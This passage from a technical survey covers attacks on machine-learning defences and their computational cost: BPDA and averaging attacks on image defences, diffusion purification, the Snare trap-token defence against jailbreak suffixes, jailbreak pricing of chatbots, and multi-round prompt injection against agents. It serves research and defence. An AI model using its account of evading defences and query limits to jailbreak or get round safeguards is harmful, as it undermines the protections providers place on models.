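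Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The forward pass runs the real defence, and the backward pass replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation. Each step takes no more compute than before, but the attack often needs more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. One of the nine defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy, and BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same ε. The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA cut that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

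**Stochastic gradients** differ from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. The attacker computes several gradients for the same image and averages them, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. The gradient is the product of one factor per step. If each factor is 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 13,800. To avoid the chain, the attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, writes the image as h(z) and adjusts z instead of the pixels.

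Some of the designers had considered stronger attacks but dismissed them as requiring too much computation. One defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers called an attack over many more of these random choices "computationally impossible", but EOT lowered the network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend cleaned images with a generative model, and its designers ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the compute required. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

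### What randomness costs the attacker

Suppose that the gradient for one pixel averages 0.2 over a defence's random choices, but varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time. An average of n gradients varies √n times less, so its sign is more reliable. If every pixel behaved like this one and the variation followed a normal distribution, a 40-step attack would look like this:

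| Gradients averaged per step | Signs that are right | Effect of a step, compared with perfect signs | Forward passes for 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% | 120 |
| 10 | 74% | 47% | 1,200 |
| 30 | 86% | 73% | 3,600 |
| 128 | 99% | 98% | 15,360 |

Averaging 30 gradients raises the compute from 120 forward passes to 3,600, which is still about a third of a full AutoAttack run. This is a constant-factor increase that an attacker can manage. Athalye and colleagues found that ten gradients per step were enough against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. The attacker doesn't need to know which random numbers the defence will draw, only the distribution they come from. To rule out lucky draws, the group counted an attack on the resizing defence as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten, and the attack still succeeded on every image.

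Averaging over a defence's random choices might fail if different choices call for opposite changes to the image. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this happens with defences that purify the image, and propose an attack that concentrates on the most vulnerable random choices. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found instead that such refinements weaken the attack, and that plain averaging works better once the gradients are correct.

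### Purification, and attacks that were too weak to test it

Most purification defences use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from an image a little at a time. DiffPure, from 2022, adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise in dozens of steps before classifying the result. An attacker has to compute gradients through all those steps and average them over the noise. More steps mean more compute for the attacker, but also for the defender, who has to purify every image, including ordinary ones.

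Memory was a bigger obstacle for researchers than compute. Software normally stores the values in every layer until the backward pass needs them. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2-gigabyte diffusion model can need up to 25 gigabytes for only five steps. The original tests of DiffPure therefore used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the values. This saves memory but not time, and the gradients are approximate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the method because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a substitute loss after finding that AutoAttack failed against purification because of memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

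Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients instead. Their method keeps only the image between one purification step and the next, and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. The graphics processor then needs the same amount of memory however many steps there are, and the running time about doubles. They averaged 20 gradients per attack step. The table compares the accuracy that remained under their attack with the accuracy under earlier ones:

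| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Adjoint method | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Another diffusion defence, CIFAR-10 | *DiffAttack* | 67.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based defence, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adjoint method | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | Adjoint method | 44.4% | 34% |

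The energy-based defence takes 1,500 small random steps towards images that a network rates as more natural. Du and colleagues retrained the defence with smoother units for the exact attack. This version kept 49.8% accuracy under BPDA, so the change of units explains little of the drop to 6.1%. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images. *ADBM* (2024) reports similar figures for DiffPure at the same ε as the CIFAR-10 tests, from 42% to 49% depending on how much noise the defence adds.

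BPDA, the shortcut that had broken PixelDefend in 2018, did not work against DiffPure. DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, twice as much as under an attack using exact gradients. A researcher who relied on BPDA because it had defeated earlier purifiers would have concluded that DiffPure was highly robust.

Exact gradients are slow to compute, and a 100-step attack on DiffPure or the energy-based defence can run for several days. *Keep It Real* (2025), which is mainly about a different kind of purifier, reports an attack on a diffusion defence that was stopped after about 2,000 GPU hours. A second attack ran on two A100 processors for two days, or about one and a half GPU hours for each of the 64 images attacked. The defence had classified all 64 correctly before the attack, and it still classified nine of them (14.1%) correctly afterwards.

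Kassis and colleagues traced some of purification's apparent strength to programming errors in earlier tests. For example, rounding in one popular library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some defences also compare the image with the original while purifying it, and earlier code left this comparison out of the gradient. They corrected these errors and averaged up to 128 gradients per step.

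Kassis and colleagues also objected to testing each altered image with a single random purification. If an image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications, a single test will usually count the attack as a failure. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. When the researchers counted an attack as successful if the image fooled the classifier after any of several purifications, accuracy fell below 17.2%.

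Du and colleagues instead treat the defence as an average over many purifications, and use 50 to decide whether an image has fooled it. By this standard, some earlier attacks were weaker than first reported. DiffPure's accuracy against *DiffAttack* was 46.9% as first published, but 61.6% when Du and colleagues retested the attack. Averaging is appropriate if the defender purifies each image many times and takes a vote, while counting any failure is appropriate if the defender purifies once and lets people try again.

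Even voting gave limited protection. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that spreads smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which purification finds harder to remove. This attack brought accuracy close to zero, but it used a limit on visible difference instead of the usual bound on each pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with the table. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the accuracy of two standard purifiers falls to 0.0% under this attack and proposes a more robust one. The test covered only 64 images, again because of the compute the attack needs.

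### Secret weights and limits on queries

Keeping the weights secret doesn't remove the model's mistakes either, but it denies the attacker exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues accept secret weights as a reasonable assumption, but think a convincing defence should still withstand an attacker who knows the architecture and training method and can send queries. The difficulty of the attack then depends on how well attacks transfer from surrogate models and how many queries the provider allows. For instance, an attacker who uses GuidedRay and gives up early on difficult images needs up to 2,900 queries per success.

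A provider can look for query attacks because most of the images in one are near-copies of one another. It can store a compact fingerprint of each recent image and block an account that sends too many similar ones. With a limit of 100 similar images per account, 2,900 queries would take 29 accounts. The attacker can continue the same search from a new account, so the limit increases the number of accounts needed but not the compute. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how hard it is to open an account and whether the provider can link accounts to each other.

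Attacks that need few queries largely escape this defence. A universal perturbation takes one query per image, and the images can all be different. A query attack that starts from such a perturbation often needs a dozen queries or fewer. Query limits also work only if the provider records who sent what. Kassis and colleagues note that earlier tests assumed a block after about ten attempts, as on a login page. They add that senders can retry as often as they like against filters for spam, phishing or illegal images that keep no such record.

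### Snare: decoys in the search for a suffix

In most of the defences above, the gradient became useless as a side effect. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, reshape it on purpose. They fine-tune a language model so that a search for a jailbreak suffix leads to decoys. These are 100 "trap tokens" that rarely occur in ordinary text. The fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the model's weights towards four goals:

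1. Replacing one token of a random suffix with a trap token lowers the attacker's loss.
2. The gradient ranks a trap token above all other replacements.
3. The loss for a suffix with a trap token still stays too high for the model to comply.
4. The model answers such a suffix with harmless text instead of a refusal, so that an attack which stops at the first non-refusal stops too early.

If a suffix succeeds anyway, it may contain a trap token, which the provider can detect. Du, Fang and colleagues tested five attacks on three models with 100 harmful requests each. They report that Snare cut the average success rate from 53% to 1%, but this counts only successes without a detectable trap token. The full counts are:

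| Attack | Jailbreaks in 300 attempts | Jailbreaks traced |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 91 | 91 |
| JSAA | 15 | 10 |
| GCG | 9 | 4 |
| Probe | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 4 | 3 |

Across all five attacks, 8.3% of attempts got a harmful answer, so the 1% figure applies only if the provider blocks every prompt it traces. Tracing worked much better on Transfer than on the other four attacks, where it caught 18 of 33 jailbreaks. The threshold is low enough that a single trap token flags a prompt, so this half of the defence amounts to a blocklist of 100 tokens. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary texts on two of the models and 5% on the third.

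The evidence that Snare withstands adaptive attacks is thin. Its designers ran the adaptive tests themselves, with one attack, GCG, on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where GCG succeeded 28% of the time without the defence. They gave the attacker the full list of trap tokens and let the search avoid them. The attack never succeeded, even after 4,000 steps, but its average loss fell from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000, so the search was still making slow progress. The results also suggest that the trap tokens aren't what stops GCG, because the attack failed even with all of them banned, and in an ordinary run only 20% of the final suffixes contained one.

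The evaluation omits an obvious test, Transfer with the trap tokens banned. Transfer succeeded on 30% of attempts and was detectable only by those tokens. Attackers can also avoid searching for suffixes. DrAttack, which breaks a request into parts and reassembles it, still succeeded on 21% of requests to the defended Qwen model, down from 56%. Snare's second goal trains the model so that its gradient points the wrong way, which Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 as a known and incomplete form of defence.

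Similar defences have also held up poorly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 well-known defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Adaptive attacks, some by people and some by algorithms, succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Robustness or a higher price

Athalye and colleagues reject the attacker's compute as a measure of robustness. They regard two models as equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often on both, even if it takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other. They also think it meaningless to limit a test to a few thousand steps, since a real attacker faces no such limit. On this view, a defence that only blocks an optimiser gives false confidence, because someone will eventually find a better optimiser. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder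 to Solve and to Evaluate*, complain that many tests of defences still lack rigour after a decade of such failures, and that language models have made good tests harder to design.

The opposing view is that security normally consists of making attacks harder. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes a burglar with tools would need. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the related view that several imperfect layers of defence may be enough in practice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, rates commercial chatbots by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

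The two sides disagree less about the defences of 2018 than this suggests. A defence makes attacks harder to compute only if the best available attack needs more compute. BPDA takes no more compute per step than ordinary PGD, so those defences also failed by this measure. Purification is harder to judge, because one and a half GPU hours per image could stop a spammer who needs a million images but would hardly hinder someone who needs one.

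One way to tell whether a model is robust or just takes more compute to attack is to give the attack more compute and see whether its success rate keeps rising. On the adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier, 50 times as much compute lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. With random resizing as the defence, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero once the attacker averaged over enough random choices, so the defence had only increased the compute needed for a successful attack.

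*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) ran a test of this kind on AI agents that read outside content. An attacking language model tried to manipulate each agent over several rounds and could learn from the agent's earlier replies. Attacks succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, so a one-round test would have made the agents look almost secure, but 7.9% to 16.8% succeeded within 15 rounds. Repetition could explain much of that increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Pooling three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best single model, for three times the budget.

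If success stops rising, the model may be robust, but the optimiser may also be stuck. Athalye and colleagues list signs of a stuck optimiser:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Increasing ε doesn't increase success, or success stays below 100% even with no limit on ε.

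The defence that encoded pixels as ones and zeros showed one of these signs before anyone broke it. Its adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from another model.

Snare passes the budget test in the narrow sense that GCG's success stayed at zero. Most of the other checks don't apply to it, because a suffix has no ε. DrAttack uses no gradients and succeeded where GCG failed, which could be a warning sign. But DrAttack was also the stronger attack on the undefended model.

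### The cost of designing an attack

The formula at the start of this section leaves out the work of designing an attack. For N inputs, the attacker's total cost is

D + N × C,

where D is the cost of working out how to attack the defence and C the cost of running the attack on one input. BPDA barely changed C, but someone had to invent it and then choose an approximation for each defence. After that, anyone could reuse the code. FAR.AI's prices are closer to D than to C, because a universal jailbreak works on many requests. Spread over 1,000 requests, $14,000 comes to $14 each.

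A high D can protect a defence simply because few people are willing to put in the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so papers on attacks usually break eight or more at once. Even getting a defence to run can be hard. The group selected 211 papers that came with code but, after a few hours' work on each, could reproduce only 46. Over thirty published defences have failed under later analysis, but many others have probably never been tested against an attack designed for them.

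AI agents are now reducing the effort needed to break a defence. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether an agent given an image defence's paper and code can produce adversarial examples that defeat it. The benchmark has 75 implementations, of which 51 come from real research code and 24 are tidy versions written for a self-study course. In the first release, in March 2025, the best agents broke 21% of the real implementations and 75% of the tidy ones. The conference version, from later that year, reports 37% and 87% for a combination of agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the tidy code, at 75% and 79%, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and Sonnet only 13%. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so today's agents would probably break more.

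Agents can also improve the optimisers themselves. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at the same compute, mostly by recombining parts of those methods.

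## What defence costs, and how the two bills grow

Adversarial training, the kind of defence that held up when Athalye and colleagues broke the others in 2018, makes the network itself harder to fool. But the defender has to compute attacks one input at a time, as an attacker does, throughout training.

### The attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done their worst within the bound:

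minimise over θ: Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) ].

The part in brackets is the fixed-budget attack, solved separately for each training example i. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the defender approximates it with PGD. For each small batch, the defender runs PGD on every image, then holds the perturbations fixed and takes one gradient step on the weights. The weights change with every batch, so an image's old perturbation is out of date when the image is used again, and the defender computes a new one.

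In adversarial training, a K-step attack needs K gradients, and the weight update needs one more. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times for a ten-step attack. A defender who makes 100 passes over 50,000 images using ten-step attacks runs 5 million separate attacks. Training then takes as much computation as about 165 million forward passes, compared with 15 million without the attacks. An attacker could use the extra 150 million to run 40-step PGD on 1.25 million images.

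Measured times are slightly lower than the formula predicts. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for ordinary training, 2,053 with a two-step attack and 5,157 with a seven-step attack. The attacks made training take 2.5 and 6.4 times as long, while the formula predicts 3 and 8. This is probably because software can skip the weight derivatives in the attack steps. Each step would then take as much computation as two forward passes instead of three, and the ratios should be 2.3 and 5.7.

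The defender also loses accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, seven-step training lowered it from 78.8% to 59.9%, while raising accuracy under a 20-step attack from zero to 22.8%.

### Getting the attack's gradient for free

A backward pass for training can also give the gradient for the image, with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation in each pass. One update is too few for a strong perturbation, so they train on each batch m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time. They also divide the number of passes over the data by m, which keeps the total computation the same as in ordinary training.

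| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

The method made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible for small groups. Shafahi and colleagues used it to train a network in two days on four graphics processors, and the network was 40% accurate under PGD attacks. One earlier group had used 53 processors and another 128, though both trained against targeted attacks.

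Other methods reuse different parts of the calculation. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes one called YOPO, for "you only propagate once". It computes the gradient at the output of the network's first layer, then reuses it for several updates of the perturbation, so each update only has to go through that layer. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps each image's perturbation from one pass over the data to the next. This works because a network changes gradually during training, so an attack computed on an earlier version transfers to the current one.

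### One step, and how it can collapse

A defender could also set K to 1 and train against FGSM, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. Researchers had long dismissed this, because networks trained that way resisted FGSM but not PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it works if each attack starts from a random point within the bound. One pass over the data then takes about as much compute as two passes of ordinary training. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 50-step PGD from ten starting points, with ε at 8 on the 0–255 scale:

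| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Both settings that gave zero train the network only on changes of +8 or −8 to each pixel value. Without a random start, a step of 8 always produces a change of that size. With a random start, a step of 16 carries every value to the edge of the bound wherever it starts. A step of 10 with a random start produces changes of many sizes. For example, a value that begins at −5 can end at +5, while one that begins at +2 goes to +12 and the projection brings it back to +8. Wong and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a restricted set of perturbations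 learns to resist only those.

They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under PGD falls to zero within a few passes over the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, where a hidden pattern triggers a particular response, and treats the training attack's own pattern as the trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights.

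A defender who tests only with FGSM would mistake a collapsed network for an excellent one. The obvious safeguard is to run PGD on some held-out images after each pass over the training data. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images take about as much compute as 30,000 forward passes, a tenth of what one pass of single-step training takes on 50,000 images.

Wong and colleagues reported cutting training time from 80 hours to 6 minutes, but only a small part of that reduction came from using one step instead of seven. General techniques for faster training, such as lower-precision arithmetic, had already cut seven-step training from 4,966 minutes to 69, although the two runs used different networks. Going from seven steps to one made training about six times faster again.

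### Universal perturbations as a starting point

The defender, like the attacker, can reuse one computation across many inputs. A method called FGSM-UAP starts each one-step attack from a universal perturbation instead of a random point. Yuan and colleagues' meta perturbation applies the same idea for the attacker.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared this method with about twenty others, using the same network, the same 100 passes over the data and no extra images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

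| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Minutes | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 37.3% | 33 | 14.9% | 135 |
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |
| "Free" | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 |
| One step, universal start (FGSM-UAP) | 49.4% | 43 | 18.9% | 183 |
| One step, no label information (LIET) | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 | 17.0% | 476 |
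| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The comparison with plain PGD favours the single-step methods, because averaging the weights during training improves PGD by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and takes almost no extra time. The best single-step methods roughly match this stronger version in about 40% of the time. Pan and Yao helped design two of the methods they compared, FGSM-UAP and LIET, but they have published the code for all of them.

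Some methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations stored earlier in training, was nearly as robust as LIET on Tiny ImageNet but needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as LIET.

Thorough testing also matters more when training uses little compute. One method, ELLE, had an average accuracy of 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. Two normal runs and one collapse would produce figures like these. Under 50-step PGD, the average was 47.2% and the standard deviation only 8.8 points, so the collapse was much less visible. Pan and Yao chose which version of each network to keep by its accuracy under ten-step PGD, but this safeguard did not catch the collapse.

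### Why robust weights may be harder to find than attacks

These methods reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by a constant factor. Complexity theory can be used to study whether the defender's problem is so much harder than the attacker's that no constant-factor saving could close the gap.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within ε is one of them, because checking a candidate takes only a forward pass and a comparison of the pixels. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that for ReLU networks this problem is also NP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A method that solved it quickly for every ReLU network would make all of NP quick to solve, which most computer scientists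 believe is impossible.

The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network can compute logical formulas. Take the formula "a or b, but not both", and let two pixels stand for a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Define

f = min(1, a + b) + min(1, (1 − a) + (1 − b)) − 1 − (distance of a from 0 or 1) − (distance of b from 0 or 1),

where each distance is to whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. ReLU units can compute every part of this. The network changes its label when f reaches 1.

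| a | b | f | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

An attacker who starts from two grey pixels with ε at 0.5 can reach any of the four corners, but succeeds only at a corner that makes the formula true. Finding an adversarial example is therefore the same task as solving the formula. With 300 pixels, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ corners. Marro and Lombardi use 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, in which a formula combines many conditions, each on three variables.

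The defender has to determine whether any weights keep the label the same for all perturbations within ε, which adds a layer to the problem. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even if the network only has to be robust at a single image. The weights must come from a permitted set, since otherwise the defender could choose a network that gives every image the same label.

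The extra difficulty is in checking an answer. An attacker can test a proposed perturbation by running the model once, but a defender testing proposed weights has to establish that no perturbation works, which is as hard as solving the attack problem. If both sides had a machine that instantly answered any NP question, the attacker could use one question to learn whether an attack exists. The defender would still have to search through the possible weights and ask a question about each candidate. Theorists expect that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP, but they have not proved it.

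### What worst-case results leave open

Marro and Lombardi offer this asymmetry as one reason attackers keep breaking published defences with small changes to known methods. They point out that formulas with the "there exist, such that for all" structure are also much harder to solve in practice. Their explanation fits the history, but simpler ones do too. The defences broken in 2018 had only hidden their gradients, which has little to do with Σ₂ᵖ. Marro and Lombardi also list other advantages for the attacker, who can study the target with ordinary queries and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

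Both theorems concern the worst case, such as networks that encode logic puzzles. On ordinary networks, a few gradient steps usually find an adversarial example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) reports large-scale experiments showing that attackers can often generate these examples in linear time.

NP-completeness is also less of an obstacle to attackers than to defenders. The hard cases are those in which a search finds no adversarial example and someone needs to know whether one exists. A defender needs that certainty, while an attacker can usually try another image.

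### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The network in the example has one pixel per variable, so if the hypothesis is true, deciding whether an attack exists can take time exponential in the number of pixels.

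In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponential bound for attacks therefore no longer has support. The attack problem is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

The new algorithm doesn't make attacks on networks faster either. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that it is nowhere near fast enough to give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. It doesn't help with problems such as planning the shortest round trip, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of attacks, since the translation would need variables for the value of every unit in the network. The algorithm also has no practical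 use on 3-SAT itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

### A defence that attacks every input

Marro and Lombardi also describe Counter-Attack, a defence that reverses the asymmetry. It runs an adversarial attack on every input as it arrives, without changing the model's weights. If the attack finds an input within ε that the model labels differently, the system flags the original input and either rejects it or passes it to a person or a slower model.

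This works because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to produce a wrongly labelled x′, then x lies within ε of x′ and has a different label. A perfect attack on x′ would find x or something nearer, so the system always flags x′.

An attacker can get through only with a larger perturbation, of size ε′. They must find an x′ that has the wrong label and is surrounded, everywhere within ε, by points with that same label. This is another "there exists, such that for all" problem, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The attacker's problem is now harder than the defender's, which is NP-complete.

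The reversal makes little difference in easy cases. Suppose the defender of the four-pixel classifier checks every image with ε = 0.05, which can move the sum by 0.4. An attacker who starts from a sum of 0.5 then has to push it below −0.4 instead of just below zero, which takes a change of just over 0.1125 per pixel instead of 0.0625. The gradient still gives the direction, so the attacker does no extra computation. Marro and Lombardi likewise expect the defence to be easy to fool when ε′ is much larger than ε.

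The defender has to check every input, including those from honest users. Checking an image with 20-step PGD adds about 60 forward passes to the one that classifies it. The check would also flag many ordinary images, including nearly half of those that Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly. Marro and Lombardi therefore see Counter-Attack as a proof of concept and a complement to adversarial training.

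The guarantee also requires an exact attack, one that always finds the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi tested how far ordinary attacks fall short. They ran seven, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and plain random noise, and compared the nearest adversarial example that any of them found with the true nearest one from an exact solver. On average, the pool of attacks overestimated the distance to the boundary by 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the dataset and settings. The error was predictable enough for a defender to correct most of it.

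The main experiment, which included the exact solver, used about 45,000 core-hours for some 41,000 combinations of image and network, or roughly one core-hour each. With faster settings, the pool alone took about eight hours on a desktop computer, or less than a second per combination.

These results come from tiny networks, with 2,000 to 80,000 weights, because the solver can't handle large ones. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver failed to find the exact distance. If those were the harder cases, the true average error could be larger. The images were also ordinary ones, whereas an attacker who knew about the check could look for an image on which all seven attacks do badly.

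### When attacker and defender both double their compute

Worst-case theorems can't show how the compute needed for attack and defence grows for models people actually train. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured this for two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

Most of the models were classifiers with two possible answers, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The six tasks were to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the less harmful of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and decide which of two words is longer. A seventh test, run only on Qwen2.5, measured how often chat models refuse harmful requests.

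The main attack was GCG, which added ten tokens and ran a separate search for each text. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts. They lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training because short attacks soon stopped working.

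Unlike adversarial training on images, this procedure reuses old adversarial examples, because attacking the model to find new ones takes nearly all of the defender's compute. A round with 64-step attacks tests about 1.6 million candidate suffixes (200 × 64 × 128) before training on 1,000 texts.

On several tasks, just five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Increasing model size alone was less reliable. Without adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters, and on the word-length task, size made no difference.

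To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute per text an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie close to a line, which means that

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s,

where s is the slope of the line. An s of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. In these experiments s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need 1.4 times as much compute after one doubling, and ten times as much after the defender had increased theirs a hundredfold.

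The defender, however, uses compute once per model, while the attacker uses it for every text. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. That defence took as much compute as attacking ten emails, and it raised the attacker's average from two attempts per success to more than ten. At the 2% success rate used for the comparison, an attacker needs about 50 attempts per success. So although the slope favours the attacker, the defender can use less compute in total if the attacker needs many successes.

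The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew, because with the same amount of defence, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues infer that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. No model they tested had reached that point.

An attacker may be able to change the attack instead of using more compute. Training against GCG suffixes also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker put the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, but smaller ones often didn't. No model reliably kept its protection when the tokens came at the start. The slope was also worse for the defender against attacks that the training hadn't covered.

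### How the cost of defence grows with model size

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used data published by Howe and colleagues to ask how much defence a larger model needs for the same level of safety. Canale registered the method and the decision rule before looking at any results. The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10% on spam, with 128 steps per email, and accuracy on unaltered emails had to stay within two points of its starting value. The analysis covered eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice, and all 16 runs reached the target.

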